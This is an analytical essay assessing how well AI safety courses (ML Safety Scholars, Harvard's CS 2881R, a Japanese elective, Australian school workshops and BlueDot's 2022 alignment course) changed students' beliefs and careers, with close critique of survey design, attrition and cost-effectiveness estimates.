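The survey also covered risk estimates and career plans, which Woodside presents in charts. He writes that many graduates were actively trying to work in AI safety and that the course had made them more confident in that choice, while some had become less keen to do safety research. He found no significant difference in gender, year of study or region between graduates who put the probability of existential catastrophe above 50% and the others. All of these answers come from the final survey, so they don't show how much graduates' risk estimates had changed.

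### Asking once about a change

The Center asked students once, in effect, whether the course had changed their minds about the importance of AI safety, rather than asking in June and again in August how important they thought it was. To answer, students had to remember what they thought in June, compare it with their current view, and decide how much of the difference to attribute to the course. They may have misremembered their earlier view, as participants in the 2021 Cambridge round could have done. They may also have overstated the course's effect, since most people like to think that a summer's work taught them something.

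The two methods can give different results for the same person. Suppose a student would have rated the importance of AI safety at 9 out of 10 on both dates. Two surveys would record no change. But if the Center asks him in August whether the course made the problem seem more important, he might well say yes, because he now understands arguments he had taken on trust. He may be right even though his rating stayed the same, because a scale that stops at 10 leaves little room for an increase. Two surveys of such a committed group could have hit the same ceiling as the Harvard surveys did on the extinction statement.

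Asking about the course directly helps because it encourages students to leave out whatever they picked up from friends and the news. However, the answers show only the direction of change, so some of the 44 may have moved a long way and others barely at all. A student can also come to think the field is more important without changing his estimate of the risk, because he has seen research problems he could help solve.

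### The 41 who left

Woodside counts 41 students who dropped out, which with the 63 graduates makes 104. None of the 41 took the graduation survey, so the 100% response rate covers only 61% of those who started. For the share of the whole group who came to see AI safety as more important, the bounds for missing answers are

$$\frac{44}{104} \approx 42\% \;\le\; \text{true share} \;\le\; \frac{44+41}{104} \approx 82\%$$

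Only one graduate came to think AI safety was less important, but by the same arithmetic, the share among all 104 could be anywhere from 1% to 40%.

The reasons for leaving make the extremes unlikely. Students could have more than one reason. Thirteen had personal, family or health problems, 12 wanted to spend the time on other things, and eight found the work harder or slower than they had expected. Another eight had plagiarised, and four never handed in the first assignment. Applicants had ticked a box saying they were available for 30 to 40 hours a week, but many had assumed the figure was exaggerated.

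Few of these reasons seem to be judgments about AI risk, although "other things" could include a subject that a student had come to think mattered more. People who left early had seen little of the safety material, so many of them probably hadn't changed their minds in either direction. If those who left had been half as likely as the graduates to say that AI safety seemed more important, about 56% of the whole group would have said so.

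Women's odds of dropping out (the number who left divided by the number who stayed) were 5.5 times men's, with an 80% confidence interval from 2.6 to 12. The usual 95% interval would run from roughly 1.7 to 18, so women were fairly clearly more likely to drop out, but how much more is uncertain. Among women, 20% left for personal, family or health reasons and 17% because of plagiarism, compared with 9% and 5% of men. The organisers judged many students' gender themselves, because they didn't have everyone's own answer until the final survey.

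Woodside thinks he should have spent more time following up with students who fell behind, "especially women". He also regrets being slow to offer extensions, since some students probably left because they didn't expect to get one. Men made up 78% of the graduates. None of the other factors he tested, including whether a student had already finished a reading group, was significantly related to dropping out. This is mildly reassuring, because it gives no sign that the course lost mainly the students with the least background in AI safety, but an analysis of about 100 students could easily miss a moderate difference.

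### Too few counterarguments

Woodside writes that the course should have included more counterarguments to the case for AI risk, and that he would now assign a set by Katja Grace of AI Impacts. The curriculum did include some criticism. In week five, students had to analyse sceptical claims, such as that deep learning can't be deceptive because it is only matrix multiplication. In later weeks they had to pick out the strongest and weakest criticisms of various lines of safety research, but those criticisms came from essays in which Woodside and Hendrycks argued that the research was worth doing.

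An objection is usually weaker when an opponent summarises it, and students asked to analyse a bad argument for scepticism may conclude that there are no better ones. The omission could have affected the survey results, since counterarguments seemed to matter in the AI Impacts poll. If the course had included a stronger opposing case, the split might have been less lopsided than 44 to 1. The result would also have been more informative, because students who still thought AI safety was important would have tested that opinion against the best objections.

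### When losing interest is a good result

Woodside doesn't think it is "necessarily a bad thing" that some graduates became less keen to do safety research. Many students used the course to test whether the work suited them, and he suggests that those who found it didn't might contribute in some other way. A student who learns in one summer that she dislikes writing machine learning code loses much less time than if she found out in the third year of a PhD. If a course raised everyone's interest, its students might not be learning what the work is like.

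The argument is reasonable within limits. If the organisers count a rise in interest as a success and a fall as a useful discovery, no survey result could show that the course went badly. They would also need to know why interest fell. Woodside concedes that the deep learning section moved too fast, and a capable student who spent three weeks lost in it may have concluded that she was unsuited to the field when she only needed more time. A follow-up could ask what the discouraged students did next, to distinguish students like her from those who were unsuited to the field.

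It is also unclear how well this course tested fit for research. Most of it was lectures, assignments and reading, and only the optional project resembled research. One graduate was "still fairly unsure" about being a good fit, and doubted that the course had time to test this. First- and second-year undergraduates were significantly more likely than older students to say that the course had made them think they were a good fit, and students in the United States were less likely to say so. But Woodside compared nine survey answers across gender, year of study and region, and with 27 comparisons, one or two would usually look significant by chance.

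### The follow-up that didn't appear

Woodside wrote that the real test would be what the students were doing later on, which the Center planned to ask them the following spring. The Center doesn't appear to have published any such survey. In its review of the year, the Center for AI Safety (2023) reported on its newer courses and did not mention what the 2022 scholars went on to do. The public evidence on this course therefore goes no further than the students' stated plans.

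In May 2023, in the comments on the announcement by TW123 and colleagues, an organiser told a prospective applicant that the course would not run that year. The Center had already moved to a shorter version. *Announcing an Empirical AI Safety Program* introduced an eight-week course for people who already knew deep learning, and *Intro to ML Safety Virtual Program* announced a later round that took 5 to 10 hours a week and paid a $500 stipend.

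### Turning students into research-years

The Center had no data on careers, so it estimated them in *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023). The paper expresses a programme's benefit in quality-adjusted research years, or QARYs. One QARY is a year of full-time work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability at the peak of their productivity. The work must be as relevant to safety as research on adversarial robustness, which means making AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them.

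The model adds up each participant's expected research over the next 60 years:

$$Q = s \times a \times \int_0^{60} h(t)\,r(t)\,p(t)\,d(t)\,k(t)\;dt$$

$s$ is the participant's expected value as a researcher compared with a research scientist, and $a$ is their ability. Inside the integral, $h$ is the time they spend on research in year $t$, $r$ is the relevance of their topic, $p$ is their productivity, $d$ is a discount for research done later, and $k$ is the chance they are still working in AI. The benefit of the programme is $Q$ with the programme minus $Q$ without it, summed over participants. This is the same subtraction as $Y_1 - Y_0$, except that the Center had to estimate both terms because most of the careers hadn't started.

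In a simple example from the Center, a programme spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, who would then work for 58 years. Without the programme, they would have researched something irrelevant to safety. Each student therefore adds an expected 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs, so the ten add 11.6 QARYs, or 58 per million dollars.

The full model replaces these round numbers with estimates for each programme, including the chances that a student pursues safety seriously, enters a top PhD programme and gets a job at a leading research institution. In the model, a professor counts as ten scientists, and an engineer or PhD student counts as a tenth of a scientist. The average ML Safety Scholar has an estimated ability of about 0.9, just below the average for machine learning researchers.

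Research also loses 20% of its value for each year of delay, on the grounds that a young field grows quickly and early work shapes it more. At that rate, a year of research done eight years from now is worth about a sixth of a year done today. In the simple example, the discount alone would reduce each 58-year career to the equivalent of 2.9 years.

| Programme | Cost | QARYs gained | QARYs per $1 million |
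|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| ML Safety Scholars | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Paying a PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| Paying a research scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |

The figures for ML Safety Scholars imply about 55 students at $6,000 each, and a gain per student equal to roughly six working weeks of a scientist's time. The Center attributes the low score mainly to its expectation that the course would only slightly change the relevance of students' later research. That seems plausible, since nine out of ten students had already encountered the field.

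The Atlas Fellowship, a ten-day residential programme for selected high-school students, scored lowest. It combined a scholarship with training in reasoning and some material on AI safety. The model implies more than three times as much research per student as for ML Safety Scholars, but at about 13 times the cost (around $80,000 per student). Atlas participants were also younger, so the model discounted their future research over more years. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Atlas, which had broader aims, because the model counts only technical safety research. For the same reason, it leaves out any benefit from a student trying technical work, disliking it and moving to AI policy, which is one of the outcomes that could justify Woodside's relaxed view of falling interest.

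Most of the important inputs were judgements. The Center consulted its own staff and people who ran such programmes, but it describes most of the assumptions as "imputed second-hand following a short moment of thought" and then adjusted for consistency. The Atlas organisers were too busy to comment, so the Center leaned towards optimism where it was very unsure about Atlas. The relevance of different research topics matters most, and the Center accepts that switching between two plausible views of it could change the final figures by a factor of 1,000. The discount rate greatly affects the absolute figures but usually has little effect on the ranking, although the student group moves from first place at very high rates to joint last at very low ones.

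The last row of the table, in which one year of funding buys 84 years of research, puzzled readers. The Center replied that it had assumed a scientist ten times as able as the average researcher, working on a topic ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. These factors multiply to 100, which discounting and productivity reduce to 84. One reader found ability set to 1 in all the parameter files of the published code and asked where the tenfold figure for ability came from. With a scientist of average ability, the 170 QARYs per million would fall to 17, slightly below the figure for ML Safety Scholars.

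The high score for research stipends depends on a different guess, about whether students would do the research without the money. The Center for AI Safety's *Field Building* page describes the scholarship as $2,000 for students who have secured a research mentor. Students who already have a mentor may well do the research anyway, in which case the money changes little.

Another reader asked which critical inputs came from the Center's own views and which came from evidence such as feedback surveys. The 2022 graduation survey could have helped with a few of them, such as how many students planned to pursue safety research. But it couldn't show how many would have gone into that research without the course, which is the model's most important input. Most graduates said they wouldn't have taken the course without the stipend, but that shows only that the money changed how they spent one summer.

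## University courses for credit: Harvard's 2025 seminar and two published evaluations

Most universities ask students to rate their courses, so a for-credit class on AI safety produces some data even if nobody plans an evaluation. But universities design these forms to find out whether students liked the teaching, so a high score is weak evidence that a class changed what students believe about AI or what they plan to do about it.

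The best-documented case is CS 2881R, a graduate-level seminar that the computer scientist Boaz Barak taught at Harvard in autumn 2025. Harvard's evaluation of the course, including students' written comments, is public.

### Who took the Harvard seminar

Barak limited the number of places to keep discussion workable and because computing power costs money. In his *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025), he told students at Harvard and MIT that applying required completing a "homework zero" over the summer. The assignment was to reproduce a version of emergent misalignment, the finding that a language model trained on a narrow set of bad examples can behave badly in unrelated situations.

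Roy Rinberg, the head teaching assistant, gives the numbers in *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*. The interest form drew 274 people, and the staff chose among them by homework score, interest and background. They ended up with about 70 students, half of them experienced undergraduates and the rest graduate students. (Harvard's evaluation counts 65 and the staff's own questionnaire 69, possibly because some students came from MIT.)

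Applicants who spent part of July making a language model misbehave, with no guarantee of a place, were already interested in the subject. In their write-up of the first lecture, three students, Chooi, Siwek and Wang, explained why they had enrolled, and Chooi mentioned that he helps run AISST, the student group behind Harvard's introductory fellowships. Some students may have had more practical reasons. In the official evaluation, 14 ticked a departmental requirement as a reason for enrolling and 22 ticked "elective", though they could tick both.

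The class met once a week for almost three hours. Guest speakers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and smaller safety organisations, and the topics ranged from jailbreaks (ways of tricking a model into breaking its rules) to military uses of AI. In most weeks a group of students presented a small experiment. Everyone also reproduced a published result for a mini-project and completed a final project with a paper and a poster.

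In his introductory post, Barak laid out forecasts ranging from utopia to catastrophe and stressed how much the forecasters disagree. He wasn't trying to frighten students, as Anders had been with his philosophy classes, but he did hope to influence their careers. On the course page, Harvard's *CS 2881R* (2025), he wrote that he would see it as a great success if graduates worked in AI safety in any capacity, including at OpenAI's competitors. By his own standard, it is fair to judge the course on what its students go on to do, but not on whether they became more worried.

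### High ratings and mixed changes of mind

Harvard (2025) reports responses from 44 of the 65 students, but only 35 rated the course overall. They gave it an average of 4.43 out of 5, compared with 3.99 for the department's courses. Thirty-five students also answered a question about recommending the course. Of these, 22 recommended it "with enthusiasm" and one said they were unlikely to recommend it.

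Harvard also asked whether the course had affected students' plans for their studies or jobs. Of the 32 who answered, nine chose "very much so", nine "quite a bit", eight "moderately", five "somewhat" and one "not at all", for an average of 3.63 out of 5. This is the evaluation's closest measure of a career outcome, but it doesn't show which way plans changed. A student who had given up on becoming a safety researcher because of the course would also have ticked "very much so". Four of the five options also mean some degree of yes, so an average above 3 is less impressive than it would be on a scale from "disagree" to "agree".

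Of the students who replied, 18 (56%) said the course had affected their plans at least "quite a bit." About half the class of 65 didn't reply, so the share among all students could be anywhere from 28% to 78%.

Another question was whether the course had made students think differently about AI and its safety, including how likely things were to turn out well. About a dozen answered, and none gave a probability. One now thought AI safety was the world's most important problem. Another took some of the risks more seriously but still expected AI to be "a normal technology" in the near future, with harms such as job losses, scams and cyberattacks. A student who had never believed that AI would soon "rise up, take over, and kill us all" said the course had reaffirmed this skepticism, and was glad to find that Barak held a similar view.

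Comments elsewhere on the form were just as varied. One student wrote that the course had "further strengthened" their desire to work in AI safety research. The word "further" suggests that they already had this desire in September, so the course strengthened it but probably didn't create it. Another, who described themselves as "not extremely scared" of the risks, said the course hadn't inspired them to shift their research interests entirely. A third had learned "not to fear the rapid growth of AI" and left cautiously optimistic, convinced that the main danger lies in how people choose to use it. A before-and-after survey would probably have recorded a fall in this student's risk estimate.

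The student whose research interests hadn't shifted also praised the guest speakers and said they would "highly recommend" the course. Students can rate a well-taught seminar highly without changing their beliefs or plans, so ratings can't substitute for measuring those changes.

### A chatbot's summary of 21 answers

The teaching staff sent out their own anonymous questionnaire, and 21 of 69 students replied. Rinberg used ChatGPT to summarize the answers and published the summary with very little filtering. According to the summary, many students refined their understanding of AI safety, while some said their overall stance hadn't changed much. Interest in safety research grew most among students early in their academic careers. For others, the course confirmed an existing interest, or helped them discuss AI without making them want to work on its safety.

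This sounds plausible, and Rinberg found the official responses very similar. But the summary gives no counts, and it attributes one complaint to "some small percentage of people", which in a group of 21 could mean a single student. Without the original answers, a reader can't tell whether "many" means eight students or 18, or whether the chatbot gave a common opinion more weight than an unusual one. A reader also can't add together the responses to the two questionnaires, because both were anonymous and the same enthusiastic students may have filled in both.

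Rinberg concluded that more universities should run such a course. He thought having students reproduce the main figure from a paper and then add a variation of their own worked well, because this takes real work but is easy to grade. He also liked requiring each group to write a one-page proposal and discuss it with a teaching assistant. He would start the final projects earlier, since students had only about a month, and give credit for the weekly experiments. He doubted that the format would suit a purely undergraduate course, because it relied on students who wanted to learn and didn't care much about grades.

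Those weekly experiments are perhaps the best evidence of students' interest, because volunteering takes more effort than ticking a box on a survey. Students got no credit for the experiments and did them on top of their other work, yet a group volunteered nearly every week. Students also published 11 posts about the course on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers discuss their work. This doesn't show that the course created the interest, because the staff had selected students partly for their enthusiasm.

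### Industry work "as gospel"

The harshest comment in Harvard's evaluation was that the course "takes current industry work on AI safety as gospel". The student thought much of this work was speculative and full of problems, and wanted the whole class to argue about it. The student also complained that the staff recorded almost every session and put it on YouTube, thinking this would keep discussions from becoming controversial. Nearly identical paragraphs appear under two of the questions, so a reader could mistake this one critic for two.

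Others seem to have shared part of the concern. The staff's summary mentions a "reasonably strong desire" for more time to question guest speakers and challenge contested claims. However, in the official evaluation, 27 of the 29 students who answered a question about open discussion said they felt comfortable expressing their views on controversial topics.

Barak also works part-time on OpenAI's alignment team, which he disclosed on the course page as a potential conflict of interest. A few weeks into the semester, in *Learnings from AI safety course so far* (2025), he wrote that he wasn't yet sure how well he was handling the conflict. He was trying to invite a range of speakers but found it easier to get them from OpenAI. A commenter on Rinberg's post worried that courses with such close ties to OpenAI would brush aside the company's plans to build AI that improves itself. The schedule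 included a session on recursive self-improvement, with readings on how quickly it might happen, though the session may not have been critical of OpenAI.

A student who spends a semester listening to thoughtful people from AI companies might become both more eager to work on safety and more confident that the companies have the problem under control. Harvard's survey question about plans would detect the first change, but nothing on the form would reliably detect the second.

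### The missing survey in September

The course appears to have run again in autumn 2026, with another homework zero for applicants, but there is no sign of a before-and-after survey for either year. A survey would have taken little extra work, since the staff already had an interest form that 274 people filled in. They could have added questions about risk and career plans, then repeated them in December to measure how much each student changed. They could also have surveyed the roughly 200 people who had shown interest but not taken the course. Those people, particularly the ones who had finished the homework and narrowly missed a place, would have been a much better comparison group than ordinary Harvard students.

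In an earlier survey, in April 2024, Hirabayashi and colleagues sent every Harvard undergraduate a questionnaire about generative AI. They received 326 responses and kept the 273 that passed a reading check. Students who had taken a computer science class on AI were more likely than other respondents to agree that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They were also more likely to expect AI to surpass humans at almost everything within 30 years (p = 0.024).

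Students' choice of classes could easily produce such a gap. Suppose that 109 of the 273 students (40%, the same share as in the real survey) agreed with the extinction statement before choosing their courses. Suppose also that students who agreed were somewhat more drawn to AI classes, so that 49 of the 109 took one, compared with 49 of the other 164, and that the classes changed nobody's mind.

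| | Agreed | Didn't agree | Share agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took an AI class (98) | 49 | 49 | 50% |
| Took no AI class (175) | 60 | 115 | 34% |

These invented figures produce a gap of 16 points and a p-value of about 0.01, although the true effect of the classes is zero.

A third possibility is that neither the teaching nor an earlier belief about AI is responsible. Computer science students take more AI classes than history students do, and they probably also hear more about AI from friends, internships and the news. Students in either group could have changed their minds through conversations outside class. And the survey asked about computer science classes on AI in general, many of which may never have mentioned extinction.

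The authors, two of whom belonged to AISST, also asked students to describe their biggest concerns about AI in their own words, then sorted the answers into categories. Of the 134 entries, nine concerned extinction and 44 concerned job losses. Far more students would therefore endorse the extinction statement when asked than would raise the subject themselves. A course evaluation that used only the statement could miss a student who already agreed with it but had since begun to worry about extinction.

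### Nineteen answers from a course in Japan

A university's own course form can be as strong an evaluation as a published paper. *Beyond Prompting* (Phan, Kamioka and Nguyen, 2026), presented at the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), describes a seven-week graduate elective at a private science and engineering university in Japan. The course was also open to exchange students, and 35 people enrolled in 2024. They met weekly for three and a half hours and worked in seven groups.

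The course began with the basics of machine learning and moved on to alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. Students did no programming. Each group picked a risk, identified who it could harm, and planned how to test for it and reduce it. The course mostly covered present-day risks, such as false statements by chatbots, bias, and attacks that trick a model into ignoring its instructions. However, one guest spoke about corrigibility (whether an AI would let people correct it or switch it off).

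The university sent all 35 students an anonymous online questionnaire at the end of the course, and 19 replied. Sixteen of them (84%) said they had at least "somewhat achieved" the goal of reasoning about ethics and safety, and the same number said so for machine learning fundamentals and for knowledge of applications. Sixteen were also satisfied with the course. Because 16 students didn't reply, the share of the whole class who had at least somewhat achieved each goal could be anywhere from 46% to 91%.

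The larger problem is that students rated what they had achieved, not how much they had changed. A doctoral student who understood machine learning before the course could truthfully tick "sufficiently achieved" in week seven. Because there are no answers from the start of the course, readers can't distinguish her reply from that of a beginner who learned everything from the lectures.

On each of the three goals, two students said they had achieved nothing at all, but only one student was dissatisfied. So unless someone misread the scale, at least one student felt they had achieved nothing on a goal and was still neutral or happy about the course.

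Phan and colleagues note that the voluntary survey may over-represent satisfied students and can't establish what caused any gains, and they plan to add tests before and after the course. They didn't ask students how likely they thought a catastrophe was or whether they wanted to work in AI safety. They do report that a group later turned its final project into a workshop paper at ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference. This is more tangible than a rating, but it is one group of seven, and its members may have been planning to do research anyway.

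### A day of workshops in three Australian schools

*AI Literacy, Safety Awareness, and STEM Career Aspirations of Australian Secondary Students* (Bergh, Vassar and colleagues, 2026) evaluates one-day workshops for much younger students, aged 12 to 17, at three government schools in New South Wales, using surveys before and after the teaching. Two of the paper's authors work for Day of AI Australia, the charity that provides the workshops. "Safety" here meant deepfakes, misinformation and personal data, and nobody asked the pupils about human extinction, so the results are useful mainly for what they show about measuring change.

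The researchers collected 205 usable forms in the morning and 163 at the end of the day. Pupils rated their knowledge of AI much higher afterwards. They also got better at recognising where companies use AI. For example, the share who knew that Netflix uses it rose from 38% to 66%.

The list also included a calculator and a microwave. Like the dummy argument about music in the AI Impacts poll, these items help show whether some of that increase came from pupils ticking "yes" more freely after a day of hearing that AI is everywhere. The share who thought a calculator uses AI rose only from 29% to 30%, and for the microwave it rose from 10% to 11%, which suggests that the pupils had learned something specific.

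Pupils' attitudes hardly changed. There was no significant change in whether they expected AI to be good for society, wanted AI tools at school or felt pressure to use them. Worry about AI's effect on their future jobs changed just enough to be statistically significant (p = 0.049). But the researchers tested five such attitudes, and if the questions were independent, at least one would reach that threshold by chance almost a quarter of the time.

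Interest in a career in AI changed (p < 0.001), and the paper's text describes an "uplift" in interest in AI, computer science and engineering careers. The table of results gives no averages, only the output of a Mann-Whitney test, which compares every morning form with every afternoon form and counts how often one has the higher answer. The test statistic is negative in every row, including rows where knowledge clearly went up, so its sign doesn't show whether interest rose or fell.

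With the direction known, it is possible to turn the test result into something easier to picture. If $U$ is the published statistic and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of morning and afternoon answers, then

$$\Pr(\text{afternoon answer is higher}) = 1 - \frac{U}{n_1 n_2}$$

where a tie counts as half. A result of 50% would mean no change. The figures below are approximate because $n_1$ has to be worked out from the published effect sizes.

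| Question | Effect size ($r$) | Chance that the afternoon answer is higher |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge about AI | 0.445 | 75% |
| Understanding of how AI is trained | 0.399 | 72% |
| Confidence in using AI tools | 0.279 | 65% |
| Interest in a career in AI | 0.189 | 60% |
| Interest in a career in engineering | 0.119 | 57% |

The published effect size for computer science careers, 0.115, is inconsistent with the other figures in its row. The paper's formula gives about 0.155, so 0.115 is probably a misprint and the increase was slightly larger than published.

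### What unmatched forms cost

The pupils filled in anonymous paper forms, so Bergh and colleagues couldn't link anyone's morning answers to their afternoon ones.

This makes it difficult to deal with the pupils who went missing. At one school, 35 pupils never handed in the second form, and the researchers threw out another seven because the pupils had given the same answer all the way down. Suppose that the workshop changed nobody's interest in AI careers, and that these 42 were the least interested pupils of the original 205. If we now draw one morning form and one afternoon form at random, the morning form belongs to one of the 42 about 20% of the time, and the afternoon answer is then higher. The rest of the time the odds are even. The overall chance is

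$$0.205 + \frac{0.795}{2} \approx 0.60$$

which is almost exactly the result for interest in AI careers. So, in the most extreme case, the missing pupils could explain nearly all of that increase. I would not expect the truth to be anywhere near so extreme, but bored pupils are probably less likely to fill in a second form, so some of the increase may well have come about in this way. About 30 pupils also left the careers question blank in the morning, compared with six in the afternoon, which makes the two groups less alike still. The rise in self-rated knowledge is much safer, because 75% is far more than the missing pupils could produce.

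Matching would also have made the study more sensitive. Pupils differ a great deal in how much they like the idea of working in AI, and an unmatched comparison treats all of those differences as noise. If $\sigma$ is the spread of answers, $n$ the number of pupils and $\rho$ the correlation between a pupil's two answers, the standard error of the average change is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}} \;\text{ if unmatched, and }\; \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{n}} \;\text{ if matched.}$$

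If pupils' answers before and after have a correlation of 0.7, a study that doesn't match them needs more than three times as many pupils to be equally precise. Even with that many, it couldn't show how many pupils had gained interest and how many had lost it, as Kestin and Soares could for most of the people at their lecture. A small average increase might mean that a few pupils found a new ambition, or that many became more interested while almost as many became less so. The researchers could have linked the forms and kept them anonymous by asking each pupil to write the same made-up code on both.

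All pupils had two lessons on how AI works and its ethics. Depending on their school's timetable, they then had either two more on safety and misinformation or one on AI in different careers and industries. The researchers didn't report the two versions separately, so the extra interest in careers could have come mainly from pupils who had just had a lesson on careers. The researchers surveyed everyone the same day, and they suggest that a single workshop is more likely to make pupils curious than to change what they eventually do.

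## BlueDot's 2022 alignment course and the rise from 5% to 37% working in AI safety

In early 2022 BlueDot's founders, who still worked at EA Cambridge, ran a new round of the alignment course that Richard Ngo had designed. Two years later they looked up everyone they had offered a place and found that the share working on AI safety had risen from 5% to 37%. This is probably the best-known career result for any introductory course in the field.

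BlueDot Impact reports that it received 450 applications and made 342 offers, and that the course cost roughly £440 a student. Its staff judged that 18 of the 342 were already working on AI safety when they got their places. In 2024 they counted 123 working on it more or less full-time, and published the result that June in *2022 AI Alignment Course* (2024).

The 37% figure is slightly too high, since 123 out of 342 is 36.0%. Perhaps someone made an arithmetic error, or the staff used a smaller total for this calculation because a few people had withdrawn. The one-point difference matters much less than who the 342 people were and what the 123 were doing.

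### Offers, not graduates

The 342 are the people who received an offer. Some may have turned it down, and others probably stopped coming. BlueDot says that in 2022 it had "no idea" who was attending or doing the reading. Facilitators could report attendance on a form after each session, but they usually didn't.

The previous round gives a rough idea of how many people stayed. In summer 2021, about 120 of the 168 participants (71%) came to at least three quarters of the discussions. The same share of 342 would be about 240. Jamie Bernardi, who helped run the 2022 course and co-founded BlueDot, put the completion rate close to 80% in *How educational courses help build fields* (Bernardi, 2024). He later said in a comment that he meant people who came to all eight discussions, and that he had given the figure from memory without checking it.

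Counting everyone who was offered a place prevents attrition from inflating the result. If 240 people finished the course and all 123 were among them, BlueDot could have advertised a rate of 51% by counting only finishers. Medical researchers count everyone assigned to a treatment, including patients who never took it, for much the same reason.

Unlike a medical trial, BlueDot's count has no control group, so including people who turned down the offer makes it harder to tell what the course did. Someone who declined because they had just found a job in AI safety would count towards the rise in the same way as someone who came every week. Attendance records would at least have let BlueDot exclude such people when it gave the course credit.

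### What counted as working on AI safety

The staff used different evidence for each year. In 2022 they had each applicant's CV or LinkedIn profile and answers about their experience and career plans. In 2024 they searched LinkedIn, personal websites and blog posts for signs of "AI safety-motivated work", and surveyed alumni that January.

BlueDot doesn't define what counts as working in AI safety. It could include a PhD student who studies robustness, an engineer at an AI company or someone who runs a student group. The course organisers also decided who counted, and they could easily have leaned towards yes in doubtful cases without meaning to. If a stricter judge had rejected a quarter of the 123 people they counted, the share would have been 27%. If the organisers used a looser standard in 2024 than in 2022, that accounts for some of the rise. But they could also have missed people who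 worked on AI safety and had little online presence, as some government staff do.

The original title described people as "having an impact". BlueDot changed the wording after a reader objected that this isn't the same as working on AI safety. For the same reason, BlueDot's later figure of 25% in impactful roles isn't an update of the 37%.

BlueDot gives no response rate for its alumni survey. This matters much more for its claims about the course's effect, which depend on what alumni wrote, than for the count of 123. For the count, staff searched for all alumni, whether or not they had replied to the survey.

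BlueDot's count of newcomers may also be slightly too low. The number of people working in the field rose from 18 to 123, and BlueDot treats the net rise of 105 as the number who entered it. That is correct only if all of the original 18 were still there two years later. If three had left, 108 of the 123 would be new.

### The 85 and the 20

BlueDot divides the 105 by what they had written on their application forms. Eighty-five had wanted to work in AI safety and had tentative plans for getting into the field. The other 20 had expressed no interest in such a career, because they either intended to do something else or hadn't done any career planning.

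BlueDot says that the 20 would not be working on AI safety without the course. It doesn't claim this for the 85, but says the course helped them find good roles sooner and do better in them. So even by BlueDot's own account, the course added about 6% of the cohort to the field, while the headline rise is 31% of the cohort.

BlueDot staff compared what the 20 had planned in January 2022 with what they had done since, and read their answers to the alumni survey. On that basis, BlueDot believes that "most of the 20" would not have been in AI safety without the course, but by the end of the same post it estimates that this is true of all 20.

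A change in someone's career plans doesn't show what caused it. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, between the two dates, and Bernardi writes that the landscape "changed quite dramatically" because everyone had heard of AGI. A physics student with no interest in AI safety in January 2022 might well have become interested a year later without taking any course.

The survey answers help somewhat, because alumni know things about their own decisions that a LinkedIn search can't show. But alumni had to imagine how two years of their lives would have gone without the course, and BlueDot doesn't say how many of the 20 replied.

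Some of the 20 may also have been more interested in AI safety than their label implies. A student who has no career plans but applies for an eight-week alignment course is already fairly likely to enter the field. BlueDot doesn't say how many of the 20 were undecided and how many had definite plans to do something else. Students with other plans would be much better evidence that the course changed people's careers.

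On the other hand, some of the 85 might have failed or given up without the course, since many people who want a job in AI safety never get one. Participants' comments from the 2021 round include examples of both possibilities. One person already intended to leave a job around January 2022 to spend more time on AI safety, and found that the weekly sessions made it easier to start planning. Another said they would probably not have taken AI safety seriously at all without the course. The organisers chose which comments to publish, so the comments don't establish how common either case is.

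### How many people the course added

Let $p$ be the share of the 85 who would never have got in without the course, and $q$ the share of the 20 who would have got in anyway. The number of people the course added is then

$$A = 85p + 20(1-q)$$

BlueDot's estimate sets both $p$ and $q$ to zero. The course cost £440 for each of 342 people, or about £150,000 in total. The table shows the cost per additional person under several assumptions.

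| Who would not have got in without the course | People added | Share of the 342 | Cost per person added |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 105 | 105 | 31% | £1,430 |
| All of the 20, none of the 85 (BlueDot's estimate) | 20 | 6% | £7,520 |
| Only 11 of the 20, none of the 85 | 11 | 3% | £13,680 |
| Half of the 20, a tenth of the 85 | 18.5 | 5% | £8,130 |
| Three quarters of the 20, a fifth of the 85 | 32 | 9% | £4,700 |
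| All of the 20, two fifths of the 85 | 54 | 16% | £2,790 |

The third row takes "most of the 20" at its lowest possible meaning, and the last three rows use invented shares.

The answer depends mainly on the 85, who outnumber the 20 by more than four to one. Raising $p$ by ten percentage points adds 8.5 people, while raising $q$ by the same amount removes only two. If a quarter of the 85 needed the course, that group alone would be larger than the 20. BlueDot's estimate could therefore be too low, even if it counts too many of the 20.

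Even £13,680 is much less than a year's salary for most researchers, so the course could have been good value on quite pessimistic assumptions. It would look expensive only if nearly all of the 105 would have entered the field anyway. These costs leave out the participants' own time. Bernardi puts the workload at five hours a week for eight weeks, so if everyone attended, participants spent nearly 14,000 hours on the course in total, or almost 700 hours for each of the 20.

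### Jobs in a growing field

The number of people working in AI safety grew quickly over the same period. In 2022, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* put the total at about 400, with 300 in technical research and 100 in non-technical work such as policy. An update by the same author, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), counted about 600 technical and 500 non-technical full-time-equivalent staff.

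An increase from 400 to 1,100 people in three years is about 40% a year, which would nearly double the field in two years. But some of the increase comes from the update covering more organisations. The update's fitted trends are slower, at 21% a year for technical staff and about 30% for non-technical staff. At those rates, 400 people would become about 610 after two years.

The slower rates are probably too low because the early staff totals behind them are too high. For simplicity, each organisation was assumed to have always had as many staff as it has now. Google DeepMind, for example, is counted as having 30 safety staff both in 2010, when it was founded, and in 2025. The true increase between 2022 and 2024 is therefore likely to be between the two estimates, at roughly 50% to 100%.

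Job advertisements also increased. The careers non-profit 80,000 Hours lists vacancies that it thinks could help people reduce the largest risks from AI. *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (80,000 Hours, 2025) reports an average of 63 AI-related postings a month in 2023 and 105 a month in 2024, a rise of 67%, but gives no figure for 2022. Postings climbed throughout 2023 and then levelled off, so much of the growth came before or around the time that BlueDot was looking up its alumni. Some of the rise came from 80,000 Hours getting better at finding vacancies.

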